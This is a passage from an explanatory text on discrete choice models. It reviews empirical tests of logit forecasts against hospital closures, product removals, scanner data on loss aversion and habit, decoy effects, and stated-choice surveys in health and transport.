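Hospital records are rich too, but there the plain logit went wrong in a consistent direction. The quantity at issue is the diversion ratio, the share of an option's users who move to a given other option when the first is removed. In the trip example, closing the bus line sends 43% of its riders to the car and 57% to the train, and those two percentages are the diversion ratios. Under a logit, the diversion ratio from option j to option k for one person is

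D(j to k) = P(k) / [1 − P(j)]

For a whole population, the forecast diversion ratio is the average of the individual ratios, with more weight on people who were more likely to use the option that closes. After a real closure, researchers can measure the ratio directly. If a hospital that treated 20% of an area's patients closes and a rival's share rises from 10% to 16%, the rival has gained 6 of those 20 percentage points, a diversion ratio of 30%.

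American antitrust agencies use these ratios to judge hospital mergers. An insurer can bargain hard with one hospital if that hospital's patients would willingly go to another. When the two merge, the insurer loses that alternative, and prices tend to rise. The agencies usually have to estimate the ratios from a choice model, because hospitals seldom drop out of an insurer's network for reasons unrelated to patients' choices.

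Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, used hospital closures caused by disasters to check the estimates. An earthquake closed St. John's Hospital in Santa Monica in 1994. Tornadoes destroyed Sumter Regional in Americus, Georgia, in 2007 and Moore Medical Center near Oklahoma City in 2013. Superstorm Sandy shut NYU Langone, Bellevue and Coney Island hospitals in New York in 2012. In most places the damage was limited enough that little else changed in the surrounding area. The researchers left out the weeks around each disaster, so that injuries it caused would not distort the figures, and measured 94 diversion ratios.

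They compared these with the forecasts of eight models that researchers and regulators use, all of them variations on the logit. The simplest gives each hospital one constant and treats all patients alike. Two others replace the constants with measured characteristics, such as teaching status and nurses per bed, and add travel time. Four have both constants and travel time, and differ in how much patient detail they include. The last sorts patients into small groups by postcode, severity, age and diagnosis, and uses the shares of each group's past choices as its predicted probabilities.

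All eight models underpredicted the large diversions. For the model that sorts patients into groups, the gap between observed and predicted diversion grew by 3.5 points for every extra ten points of observed diversion among all patients, and by 4.3 points among patients whose admission was urgent or for childbirth. A hospital that took in 20% of the closed hospital's patients had a forecast of about 15%. For the three weakest models, which lacked either travel time or hospital constants, the gap grew by about 6 points for every ten. Since the diversion ratios from one closed hospital add up to 100%, forecasts that are too low for the main rivals must be too high for the minor ones.

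For merger control this is an awkward error, because the rivals that matter most are the ones whose importance the models understate.

Models that used more detail about patients were better at predicting which hospital an individual patient would choose, but no better at forecasting diversion ratios. A model with only constants and travel time forecast those ratios about as well as the far more elaborate grouping model.

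Raval and colleagues suspect that patients differ in how much they mind travelling, in ways the records don't capture. For example, two neighbours of the same age with the same diagnosis might choose different hospitals, one going nearby because she hates long trips and the other crossing the city for a specialist she likes. A model estimated on both gives them the same average dislike of travel. When the nearby hospital closes, only the first woman has to switch, and she will go to the next nearest, but the model too often predicts that she will go further. The forecast errors are consistent with this explanation. On average, the grouping model's forecasts were 1.2 points too low for nearby hospitals and 7.4 points too high for the "outside option", a catch-all for small and mostly distant hospitals.

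To test the idea, the researchers gave the simple travel-time model a random weight on travel time, making it a mixed logit. This reduced the slope of the errors by 20 to 25%. They chose the spread of the weight using patients' choices after the disasters, which a real forecaster would not have. In a stricter version, they set the spread for each closure using only the other closures, and most of the improvement remained. The mixed logit still fell short by more than 3 points for every 10.

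Doctors may account for some of the rest. Patients often go where their doctor sends them, and hospital records usually omit the doctor. Raval and colleagues give an example in which one hospital closes and two remain, A and B. One doctor refers patients to all three hospitals, while another never uses A. Before the closure, 50% of patients go to the hospital that will close, 15% to A and 35% to B. The constant ratio rule predicts that the displaced patients will split 30 to 70 between A and B. But 60% of them are patients of the doctor who never uses A, and the true split is 20 to 80, so the rule again understates the larger diversion.

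The New York records identify the operating physicians. After Sandy, 45% of the admissions by NYU's regular doctors were at Lenox Hill, a hospital that had welcomed them. The grouping model had forecast that Lenox Hill would take 7% of the displaced patients, but it took 20%. Admissions by the regular doctors of the three closed New York hospitals fell by 60% to 94%, so many patients must have changed doctor as well as hospital. The disasters are therefore an imperfect stand-in for the case regulators care about, in which an insurer drops a hospital whose doctors keep working.

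Other explanations for the errors fit the evidence less well. If a shortage of beds had caused them, the models would have overpredicted how many patients went to the five New York hospitals that filled up after the storm, but they didn't do so for any of the five. When the researchers left out the most damaged postcodes in three of the areas, the errors grew.

The logit failed here in how it reallocates patients after a closure, given their recorded characteristics. Random utility in general allows any share of the displaced patients to go to a single rival. A remaining hospital losing patients because a competitor had closed would be evidence against it.

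### Machine learning on the same closures

Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices*, then used the same six closures to compare a detailed logit with several machine-learning methods. They trained each method on records from before the disaster and used it to predict which hospital each patient would choose afterwards. Averaged over the six closures, always predicting the area's largest remaining hospital was right for 29% of patients, the logit for 40%, and random forest and gradient boosting for 46% each. A random forest averages thousands of decision trees that split patients into groups, while gradient boosting builds its trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes.

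The random forest predicted 63% more choices correctly than the logit in Moore, but 2% more in Americus, partly because the closures changed people's options by different amounts. Moore Medical Center had 11% of its area's patients, while Sumter Regional in Americus had 50%, so half the area's patients had to find a new hospital. Averaged over the closures, the two best methods beat the logit by 24% among patients from groups that had seldom used the closed hospital, and by 12% where it had treated more than 30% of the group. In Americus, among patients with at least a 50% chance of having gone to the closed hospital, the random forest did 1% worse than the logit and boosting did 4 to 5% worse.

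Raval and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a regression to set the weight on each method's predictions. The logit's weight was 2% on records from before the disasters and 9% on records from afterwards, rising to 18% for the patients most affected.

A random forest predicts a patient's choice from the choices of a group of similar patients. If most of that group used the hospital that closed, few choices remain to predict from. Raval and colleagues found that using larger groups did not fix this. They suggest that the logit does better because it has built-in knowledge that distance matters mainly through travel time, so it can use choices in one postcode to predict choices in another. They reached this explanation by ruling out a rival one, so it has less direct evidence than the pattern it explains.

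The comparison doesn't test the logit's most doubtful assumption, that displaced patients spread out as the constant ratio rule says. After each closure, the machine-learning methods, like the logit, removed the closed hospital and scaled up the remaining probabilities in proportion. The score counted only which hospital had the highest predicted probability, and scaling doesn't change that. The gap between 46% and 40% is therefore evidence that the logit's linear formula, though detailed, missed patterns in who goes where.

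### Removing products on purpose

Disasters are rare, and they change more than the available options. In *An Experimental Approach to Merger Evaluation*, Conlon and Mortimer (2013) created smaller shocks by removing six best-selling snacks from vending machines, one or two at a time. Because demand for snacks also varies for other reasons, they compared sales with those in similar weeks when the machines were fully stocked. Many buyers switched to the remaining products, and how many did so differed significantly between manufacturers. In some cases, enough buyers switched that a merger between the two manufacturers would have drawn closer scrutiny from regulators.

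An experiment like this tests a forecast of what happens when a product is removed. The same forecast may still fail for a price rise, which can drive away different people. Suppose half of the bus riders in the trip example own a car and half don't. If the fare goes up by a dollar, most of those who leave will be car owners, and most will drive. If the line closes, the others will have to leave too, and they'll take the train. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) shows that the diversion ratios for a price rise and for a removal average the same individual ratios with different weights. Only the plain logit and a model in which demand is a linear function of prices make the ratio the same whatever drives people away. In a well-known set of car-market data, by the paper's calculation, the share of departing buyers who would buy no car at all is about 30%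 smaller when a car model is removed than when its price rises slightly.

Retail records cover far more product removals than experiments do, but without the experimenter's control. In *Using Diversion Ratios as a Measure of Brand Performance*, Mummalaneni and Zhang examined roughly 50,000 cases in which American grocers stopped stocking a peanut butter between 2001 and 2011. Brands with a moderate amount of shelf space kept the most customers when one of their products was removed, and brands with very little or a lot kept fewer. Mummalaneni and Zhang warn against using diversion ratios for predictions about future removals, because shops and manufacturers choose what to drop, often for reasons related to demand. Their method uses no utility model, so the study does not test a logit forecast.

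### What a good forecast reveals about how people choose

Boston provided the most direct comparison of two accounts of how people choose. The logit assumes that a family adds up the value it places on distance, test scores and everything else. The rule of thumb assumes that a family compares two schools on a list of criteria, in order, and chooses by the first one on which they differ. The two were surprisingly close in predicting which school a given K1 family would rank first. The logit was wrong 54% of the time and the rule 59%, while random guessing would be wrong 93% of the time. The logit was clearly better at predicting each school's share of first choices. On average, it put 20% of a neighbourhood's first choices in the wrong school, compared with 41% for the rule, which did worse because it does not allow similar families to want different schools.

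So the rule fails as a single description of everybody, but Pathak and Shi didn't test a version in which each family has its own list. Elimination by aspects, in which people discard options feature by feature, satisfies random utility. A logit might well forecast the choices of a crowd of such people tolerably, even though none of them adds anything up.

McFadden suggests why simple models of self-interest might often give approximately correct forecasts, even though people don't consciously maximise anything and perhaps couldn't. He draws a map of the wine country around Bordeaux in which an optical illusion makes St. Emilion look closer to the city than Margaux, although the distances are equal. Travellers have learned not to trust the look of a map, so they add up the distances when they plan a trip. He thinks habits like this keep people's choices close to their own interests.

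The hospital closures have the same limitation as evidence. A woman who hates travelling and a woman whose doctor mentions only the two nearest hospitals leave identical records. The weight on travel time reflects the first woman's tastes, but for the second it reflects her consideration set, the options she actually looks at. Conlon and Mortimer's account of diversion ratios holds whether people weigh every product or overlook many of them, so the ratios are useful to a regulator but barely help to tell the two kinds of people apart. The difference matters for changing where patients go, because a better shuttle service would sway the first woman and a letter to the doctor would sway the second.

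A forecast can be more informative about the effect of presentation. Boston's new plan came with a website that, unlike previous brochures, listed each school's tier next to its name. If families had followed the labels, the old weights would have underpredicted demand for top-tier schools. The share of families who put a Tier 1 school first was no higher than the logit had predicted in K1, and only a few percentage points higher in K2. The rule of thumb predicted that more than half of families would put a Tier 1 school first, but fewer than 35% did. The website and the new lists were introduced together, with no comparison group, so an opposite effect of something else could in principle have masked an effect of the labels.

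Closures and removals could also reveal the attraction effect, because a target should lose share when its decoy disappears. To detect that loss, researchers would need to know which option is the decoy and have forecasts accurate enough to distinguish a loss of a few points from ordinary error. The hospital forecasts were off by about 5 points for a rival that took a fifth of the displaced patients.

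## Purchase records: price losses, habit, attention and decoys

Shops record sales every day. Loyalty cards and household panels, whose members scan their shopping at home, follow the same people for months or years, and insurers and booking sites keep similar records of larger decisions. In these records, people are spending their own money. The records also show which brand each household bought last time and what it paid, so researchers can look for patterns that a single choice per person cannot reveal.

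Purchase records contain less information about the options people turned down. A till stores the price of the bottle a customer bought, so researchers have to work out the prices of the others from other customers' purchases. The records also don't show which bottles the customer looked at. Shops choose their prices and stock to suit their own customers, so people who see different prices and products may also have different tastes.

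Differences between people are the main difficulty in interpreting purchase records. A group's overall choice shares can violate the constant ratio rule even when every member obeys it, as with the bus lovers and bus haters. Similarly, differences between people who have no bias can produce records that look like loss aversion or habit.

### Prices above and below a reference price

A shopper who usually pays $5 for coffee may mind paying $6 more than she enjoys paying $4. To represent this, researchers split the price into two attributes, the amount below a reference price R and the amount above it. The price part of the utility is then

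V = β_G · max(R − p, 0) − β_L · max(p − R, 0)

where p is today's price, β_G is the weight on a gain and β_L the weight on a loss. At any price at most one of the two terms differs from zero. The ratio β_L/β_G measures loss aversion, and a ratio of 1 brings back a straight line in price.

Suppose a one-dollar gain raises V by 0.4 and a one-dollar loss lowers it by 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. Cutting the price of the coffee from $5 to $4 raises V by 0.4. If shoppers then come to see $4 as the normal price, going back to $5 puts V at −0.6, lower than before the sale. A shop that runs frequent promotions would want to know whether its customers behave like this.

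Hardie, Johnson and Fader (1993), in *Modeling Loss Aversion and Reference Dependence Effects on Brand Choice*, added reference points for price and other attributes to a multinomial logit and estimated it on supermarket scanner data. The model fitted better than a standard logit in both the estimation period and a later forecast period, and its weights showed significant loss aversion. According to Park, Jun and MacInnis, the loss aversion was stronger for quality than for price.

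Bell and Lattin (2000), in *Looking for Loss Aversion in Scanner Panel Data*, objected that shoppers who differ only in how much they care about price can produce the same result. For example, a shop might sell four orange juices at $3, $4, $5 and $6. Bargain hunters, who lose 2 units of utility per dollar, usually buy the $3 juice, while the other customers, who lose only 0.5, usually buy the $6 one. If each person's reference price is what she usually pays, every other price is a loss for the bargain hunters and a gain for everyone else. A researcher who estimates one gain weight and one loss weight for all shoppers therefore gets the loss weight from the bargain hunters and the gain weight from the others. The estimated loss-aversion ratio is near 4, although each shopper's true ratio is 1.

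Bell and Lattin checked this on refrigerated orange juice and then on 11 more product categories. In all twelve, allowing for differences in price sensitivity lowered the estimate of loss aversion. Often the estimate was no longer significant, though in some categories an effect remained. They also tried a model in which each brand has its own reference price. Bargain hunters and big spenders see the same brand above and below its usual price about equally often, so in this model price sensitivity is no longer correlated with losses. Its estimates of loss aversion were small and insignificant. The objection also weakens the forecasting result of Hardie and colleagues, since a reference price may improve a forecast simply by identifying the bargain hunters.

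Later studies still find loss aversion. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), in *A Meta-analysis of Loss Aversion in Product Choice*, combined 109 observations from 33 studies of brand choice, all based on random-utility models. They found loss aversion overall, but it varied widely between research settings. The Healthcare Economist blog post *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) gives their estimates of the loss-aversion ratio as 1.49 in a base model and 1.73 in an enhanced one. Both are below the average of 1.955 that Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) report for loss aversion in general in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, which covers 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology and other fields. Averaging cannot remove a bias that most of the underlying studies share, so the 1.49 estimate is reliable only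 to the extent that the original studies accounted for bargain hunters.

Adding attributes fixes the linear model here, as long as the reference price comes from the shopper's past and not from the other products on the shelf. Letting price sensitivity vary between people at the same time is harder, and researchers usually use a mixed logit for it.

### Habit or stable taste

People tend to buy the brand they bought last time. They may have preferred it all along, or the last purchase may itself make the next one more likely, or both. Economists call the second effect inertia, or "structural state dependence". With inertia, a discount today also increases sales next month, whereas if people only have stable tastes, its effect ends when the discount does.

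To represent inertia, researchers add a yes-or-no attribute:

Vᵢ = δᵢ − αpᵢ + γLᵢ

Here δᵢ is the household's taste for brand i, α is the weight on price, and Lᵢ equals 1 if the household bought brand i last time and 0 otherwise. The weight γ measures inertia.

A logit can easily produce a positive γ even when past purchases have no effect. Suppose half the households choose brand A on 90% of trips, the other half choose brand B on 90%, and no purchase affects the next. A household then repeats its last choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A logit that gives all households the same tastes can explain this only through habit, so it estimates γ at about 1.5. With a price weight of 0.4 per dollar, that has the same effect as a discount of nearly $4.

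To separate habit from differences in taste, a model can let tastes vary between households and test whether any inertia remains. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, used a flexible distribution of tastes, so that an unusual distribution would not be mistaken for habit, and still found inertia. They also ruled out drifting tastes, such as a craving that lasts for several trips, as the cause. Of the economic explanations they examined, a form of loyalty that grows out of past purchases fitted their data, while those based on searching for or learning about products did not.

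Estimates like these depend on discounts. If a household tries a brand because it is on sale, then keeps buying it at full price more often than its tastes predict, the model counts the excess as inertia. The estimates also depend on how the researcher treats the start of the record, because a household's first recorded purchase already reflects years of taste and habit. Using simulations and shopping panels, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) show in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that the popular shortcuts for this problem can make estimates of γ wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long panels.

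A different approach avoids both difficulties. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, used hurricanes that made Americans stock up on bottled water. In the two weeks around a storm, the share of brands that were new to a household rose from 20% to 30%, presumably because the usual ones had sold out. They then compared each household's first purchase after the storm with its last purchase before it. Without inertia, these would match as often as purchases on any two earlier trips, whatever the household's tastes. If there were inertia, some households would stay for a while with the brand they had switched to because of the storm, so matches would be less frequent for several weeks.

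Levine and Seiler found no drop. In their main analysis, which covered 2,201 affected households and fourteen hurricanes between 2006 and 2017, buyers returned to their old pattern at once. When they estimated a standard choice model on bottled-water purchases, they did find inertia, about as much as Simonov and colleagues had found for margarine. The model implied a drop after a storm that was far outside the margin of error of the hurricane estimate, so a lack of data does not explain the disagreement.

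Levine and Seiler suspect that discounts give a misleading measure of habit. A shop that cuts a brand's price often also advertises it or gives it a better shelf, and if the advertising or better shelf outlasts the price cut, its effect on sales looks like habit. The hurricane test needs fewer assumptions and is the better evidence for water. But few people have strong feelings about water, and one emergency purchase may be too little to form a habit. Levine and Seiler also inferred the empty shelves from sales rather than observing them. They cite a study of Chilean beer by Figueroa and colleagues, in which an earthquake took leading brands off the shelves for several weeks and the brands' market shares were lower afterwards. In her dissertation, Levine (2023) found that past choice strongly affects where people shop for groceries.

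As with loss aversion, the formula can represent habit with one more attribute, "bought last time", and the model remains a random-utility model on each trip. But the weight on this attribute also picks up any differences in taste that the rest of the model leaves out. A high weight is therefore a good predictor of the next purchase whether it reflects habit or taste, but it is poor evidence about what a discount will do.

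### Options that people never look at

Both kinds of model so far assume that the shopper weighs every option. A consideration-set model drops this assumption. It gives each group of options C a probability π(C) that a person looks at exactly that group, and then adds up the logit choices made within each:

P(i) = Σ π(C) · exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

The first sum runs over every set C that contains option i, and the second over the options j in C. With ten brands there are 1,023 possible sets, and the records do not show which one each shopper considered.

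Suppose 30% of the commuters in the trip example never think of the train and the rest consider all three options. The car then gets 27% of the trips, the train 23% and the bus 50%. An ordinary logit can match these shares exactly with a constant of −0.49 for the train, which has the same effect as adding $1.23 to the fare.

Overall shares therefore cannot distinguish options people dislike from options they haven't seen. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses responses to price changes instead. In a logit where everyone considers everything, a small rise in the price of option j adds α · P(j) · P(k) per dollar to the share of option k. The formula is the same with j and k swapped, so a small rise in the train's price adds as much to the car's share as an equal rise in the car's price adds to the train's (3.1 points per dollar in the original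 trip example). This symmetry does not depend on the logit, because the people who switch from j to k are those who were almost indifferent between the two, and the same group would switch the other way if k's price rose.

Inattention can upset the balance. Some people keep last year's insurance plan unless something prompts them to look at the alternatives. A higher premium on their own plan makes some of them look, and some of those leave. A higher premium on a rival plan has no such effect, because people who aren't looking never see it. Suppose an extra dollar on the old plan adds 3 points to the rival's share, an extra dollar on the rival adds only 1 point to the old plan's share, and the rival's share is 10%. Dividing the 2-point gap by 10% shows that the extra dollar on the old plan increased the number of people who look around by a fifth, for example from 25% of customers to 30%.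 Working out the actual percentage who look around requires a further assumption, such as that everybody does so once the premium is high enough.

An earlier version of the paper, *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose* (Abaluck and Adams, 2017), describes three applications of the method. In a laboratory experiment, the method recovered both preferences and the probability of considering each item from the final choices alone. The other two were to hotel bookings on Expedia and to Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance for older people.

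The test can miss inattention or wrongly indicate it. If 30% of commuters ignore the train whatever it costs, each group of commuters responds symmetrically, so commuters as a whole do too, and the test detects nothing. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) points out that symmetry need not hold even among fully attentive people if there are income effects, meaning that paying more for one thing changes how much people will spend on others. These effects hardly matter for yogurt, but they could for insurance premiums or a week in a hotel.

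Grocery data suggest that partial attention is common. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) reports estimates for shoppers choosing breakfast cereal from General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker, the store brand and all others. Some shoppers considered only one of these five options, while others considered two, three, four or all five. Once the model allowed for this, General Mills was the best option in only one market. A brand may owe much of a large market share to shoppers noticing it.

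Whether a linear random-utility model can handle inattention depends on what drives attention. If a person's chance of noticing the train doesn't depend on the other options, the model can treat an unnoticed train as one with extremely low utility. A mixed logit with a widely varying constant for trains will then predict choices well, though it would be misleading to read its weights as tastes. But if a higher price for an insurance plan makes its customers notice rival plans, the rivals' effective utility depends on that plan's price. No attribute of the rivals themselves can represent this, so the researcher needs the consideration-set formula.

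In the insurance example, a customer who keeps the same plan for years may be loyal to it or may never have looked at another. The attribute "bought last time" gets a positive weight in both cases.

### Decoys on real shelves

The attraction effect is the hardest of these patterns to find in shop records, because it depends on products that few people buy. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for it in 3.6 million wine purchases that 755,158 loyalty-card holders made at a British grocery chain between August and October 2019. Most customers bought a single bottle per visit, so the wines were competing with each other.

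The records didn't show which wines were on the shelf, so Devine and colleagues assumed that customers who bought different wines in the same shop on the same day could each have bought any of those wines. They kept the 24,803 choice sets that had 5 to 20 wines. They measured quality by average star rating on Vivino, an app where drinkers rate wines. They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines, which they called targets. In each pair, one wine was cheaper, the other had the higher rating, and buyers overall liked the two about equally.

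Laboratory experiments usually add a single decoy, but here each pair had several other wines around it. The researchers therefore averaged the price and rating of those other wines and checked whether either target beat this average on both. When neither did, customers split evenly between the targets. When only the cheaper target did, its share rose to about 52%, and when only the better-rated one did, the cheaper wine's share fell to about 49%. Devine and colleagues put the overall effect at roughly 1%, and it grew with the proportion of surrounding wines that the target beat. They estimate that a shift of 1 to 2% towards the more expensive wines could have brought in about £19,000 over the three months for the choice sets they studied.

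Frequent wine buyers showed much less of the effect, or none. They may know the wines and not need to compare prices and ratings, or they may just buy their usual bottle. Devine and colleagues add that star ratings may be a poor measure of what experienced buyers think of a wine.

A wine that nobody bought that day cannot appear in the inferred choice set, so the purest decoys, the ones everyone rejects, are missing. Differences between customers could also produce an apparent attraction effect even if decoys had no influence. For example, a shop in a rich neighbourhood may stock expensive wines and also have customers who prefer the more expensive target. The regression controls for the number of wines, the weekend, and the best and average price and rating in each set, which should remove some of this bias, but it has no term for the shop itself.

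The result concerns the split between two targets, so it counts against the constant ratio rule but does not test regularity. Varied tastes alone can break the constant ratio rule, but they would usually shift the split in the opposite direction, because a new wine takes most of its buyers from the wine it resembles.

A randomized experiment can rule out differences in who shops where as an explanation. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024), a Kobe University discussion paper, reports experiments on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. A typical artist might offer a plan at 300 yen and a better one at 500. The decoy is a third plan at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. Many artists on the site already offered such a plan.

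The researchers first compared artists who had added such a plan on their own initiative with artists who hadn't. Before the change, new subscribers chose the more expensive of the two ordinary plans about equally often in both groups. Afterwards, the odds of choosing it were 1.7 times as high where there was a decoy, enough to turn an even split into 63 to 37. The effect was weaker among fans who paid several artists. Artists who add a plan may also be improving their offer in other ways, so this comparison has the same weakness as the wine data.

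The experiment randomly split 8,578 artists into 7,584 who were emailed a suggestion to add a decoy plan and 994 who were not. Only 4.4% of the emailed artists added a decoy, against 0.9% of the others. The estimated effect of a decoy on artists who added one because of the email is the difference in results between the two groups divided by the difference in uptake, here 3.5 percentage points. This division also multiplies any chance difference between the groups by nearly 30.

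Over all artists with sales, the effect on sales fell just short of significance. When artists were ranked by earlier sales, it was significant only for the middle half, with no sign of an effect in the top or bottom quarter. Kato and colleagues interpret the estimate for the middle half, 5.75, as a 5.7% increase in sales. But they measured sales in logarithms, so a coefficient of 5.75 means sales about 300 times as high. That is too large to be a decoy effect, so the experiment gives no usable estimate of the effect's size. The increase also came from more subscribers, with no significant change in what each one paid, whereas a decoy should mainly move people from the cheaper plan to the more expensive one. A separate analysis of new subscribers' spending on the two ordinary plans did find a rise, but again only in the middle half and only just significant. The email may also have prompted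 artists to promote themselves more, which would bring in subscribers.

A linear formula can account for decoys if the researcher adds an attribute such as "the share of the other wines that this one beats", as Devine and colleagues in effect did. The weights are as easy to estimate as before. But a wine's value on this attribute changes whenever the shop adds or drops another bottle, so the result is no longer a random-utility model. For forecasting wine sales, the extra term would hardly be worth adding, because a shift of one or two points is small beside the 5-point errors in the hospital forecasts.

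## Stated-choice surveys

In purchase records, a wine that sells well may owe its sales to a low price, a good shelf or an advertisement. In a stated-choice experiment, researchers write the options themselves. They ask people to choose between described, hypothetical options, usually about ten times in a row, and change the descriptions from question to question. A question for commuters might ask which of these two trips they would take:

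| | Trip A | Trip B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Price | $6 | $4 |

Trip A saves ten minutes for $2, which is $12 an hour. With the weights from the trip example, most commuters would choose B. Questions that offer time at $5 an hour, then at $12 and $30, show roughly the price at which each person would stop paying.

### Choosing the questions

The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of attributes and levels, so researchers ask only some of them. *The Design of a Patient-Centered Hierarchal Composite Outcome*, a 2025 survey for a trial in patients whose cancer had spread to the bone, described outcomes by four attributes: death, physical function, days at home and return of the cancer. That gave 81 possible outcomes and 3,240 possible pairs. The researchers used only 12 pairs, chosen to keep the attributes as uncorrelated as possible. *The role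 of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* used six attributes, including deaths per thousand people and whether the patient would need a lift home, each with three levels. It split 32 questions into four sets, and each respondent answered one set of eight plus a ninth question in which one option was clearly worse.

This control makes surveys a better test of linearity than market data. In the trip example, time and price changed together, but a survey can vary them separately by offering a slow trip at a high price, even if such trips are rare in real life. It can also give travel time three or more levels, say 20, 40 and 60 minutes, so that researchers can check whether going from 40 to 60 minutes lowers utility as much as going from 20 to 40. Since the options differ only in what the question describes, advertising or better shelf placement can't distort the weight on price, although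 respondents may still assume that a more expensive option is better in some way the question leaves out.

The drawback is that nobody pays the $6 or sits through the 40 minutes.

### Predicted and actual choices in health

Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, looked for studies that compared survey predictions with what people later did. They found eight and could pool six, which covered choices such as vaccinating a newborn against hepatitis B, treating latent tuberculosis and taking a chlamydia test. The following table adds up the counts they give for each study.

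| | Accepted in reality | Declined in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Survey predicted "accept" | 565 | 135 |
| Survey predicted "decline" | 73 | 71 |

Quaife and colleagues estimate that the surveys identified 88% of actual accepters (sensitivity) but only 34% of actual decliners (specificity). They conclude that the method is moderately accurate, and better at predicting who will accept than who will decline.

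The table supports a less favourable conclusion, because the surveys were slightly less accurate than a forecast that everyone would accept. The surveys were right for 636 of the 844 people, while that forecast would have been right for the 638 who accepted. The surveys did contain some information, since 49% of the people predicted to decline did so, compared with 24% of people overall. But half of the refusals that the surveys predicted correctly came from a single study, of health checks in British pharmacies. That was the only study in which most people declined, and its survey predicted that 69% would accept when only 27% did.

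Some studies also lost track of many respondents. The Dutch vaccination study followed up 27% of its respondents, and if those who accepted vaccination were easier to trace, the surveys look more accurate than they were.

Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, extended the search to July 2024, found 14 studies and could pool ten of them. Sensitivity was almost unchanged at 89%. Specificity rose to 52%, but with a confidence interval from 32% to 72%. Specificity was higher in studies done in clinics and in studies whose models allowed people to differ in their tastes and in how consistently they answered.

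*Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* reports similar results from a Dutch experiment that asked 1,200 people about flu vaccination and another 1,200 about bowel cancer screening, varying the number of options per question. According to *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?*, a 2019 notice from the health-economics society ISPOR, the surveys could predict real choices if the model allowed for both kinds of difference between people. Numeracy was one of the characteristics that explained those differences. So some errors in health forecasts come from using a logit that treats everybody alike, and a mixed logit or similar model can reduce them without a better questionnaire.

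### Trade-offs survive better than totals

Hypothetical bias is the gap between hypothetical and real choices. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed nearly 60 studies that measured it. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no bias. Eleven of the 18 studies on consumer goods, mostly food and drink, found strong evidence of it, as did 12 of the 14 on transport. The 15 environmental studies had mixed results.

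The good record in health may partly reflect how researchers ran the tests. In all ten studies, the same people answered the survey and made the real choice, and people like to appear consistent. An environmental study that compared both designs found a larger gap between hypothetical and real choices when different people made them. The "real" choices in most of the other fields were also somewhat artificial. Participants typically made them in a laboratory, knowing that one of their answers, drawn at random, would be binding.

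Haghani and colleagues found that surveys often overstate how many people will buy at all, but do better on how people trade one attribute against another. In Lusk and Schroeder's steak experiment, people overstated their willingness to buy a steak, but the extra they said they would pay for a better one didn't differ significantly from the extra they paid when the choice was real. A study of salmon had the same result. In a study of donations to restore land after wildfires, the hypothetical donation rate was three times the real one.

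The logit can easily represent this gap. "Buy nothing" is an option with its own constant, which comes out too low in a survey because respondents don't spend real money. Real and hypothetical choices also differ in noise, which multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. A forecaster who has real uptake figures for a similar product can therefore correct the constant and the scale and keep the ratios from the survey.

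But travel time is an exception, even though the value of time is itself a ratio of weights. Drivers in an American congestion-pricing project paid considerably more to save time than survey answers implied. In a laboratory experiment on waiting, in which the two versions differed only in whether the choices had consequences, the hypothetical value of time was 70% of the real one. Haghani and colleagues suggest that people answering a questionnaire at home underestimate how unpleasant being in a traffic jam is. Respondents who oppose tolls also have a reason to pretend they would never pay them. But an Australian study found the opposite error for public transport, where the survey value of time was well above the real one.

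In health, there is little evidence on whether the trade-offs people make in surveys carry over to real life. None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested this. Haghani and colleagues cite one encouraging case, in which doctors' survey answers about medicines for alcoholism gave the same weights as their actual prescriptions, apart from the difference in noise.

Stated-choice surveys can predict behaviour better when answers have real consequences. In a study of a new music-streaming service, a survey of this kind predicted what respondents did five months after the launch better than a purely hypothetical one did. Both surveys were analysed with the same kind of model, so the improvement came from better answers. Hypothetical bias comes from the survey format, and it would distort the predictions of a model with nonlinear utility, or with no utility function, just as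 much.

### Gains and losses of travel time

The most detailed test of linearity in travel surveys is in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time* (De Borger and Fosgerau, 2008), which analysed 16,559 choices by 2,131 Danish drivers. The survey asked each driver about a recent car trip of more than ten minutes, then varied its time and cost. Each driver answered eight questions, two of each of four types, at prices of time drawn at random between 2 and 200 kroner an hour (7.5 kroner was about one euro). The table gives the median value of an hour for each type of question.

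| The driver chooses between | Value of an hour |
|---|---|
| The usual trip, or a faster and dearer one | 8.7 kroner |
| A faster trip at the usual cost, or a cheaper one taking the usual time | 14.6 kroner |
| A slower trip at the usual cost, or a dearer one taking the usual time | 24.9 kroner |
| The usual trip, or a slower and cheaper one | 38.4 kroner |

If utility were linear in minutes and kroner, all four numbers would be the same. Instead, drivers demanded more than four times as much to give up an hour as they would pay to gain one.

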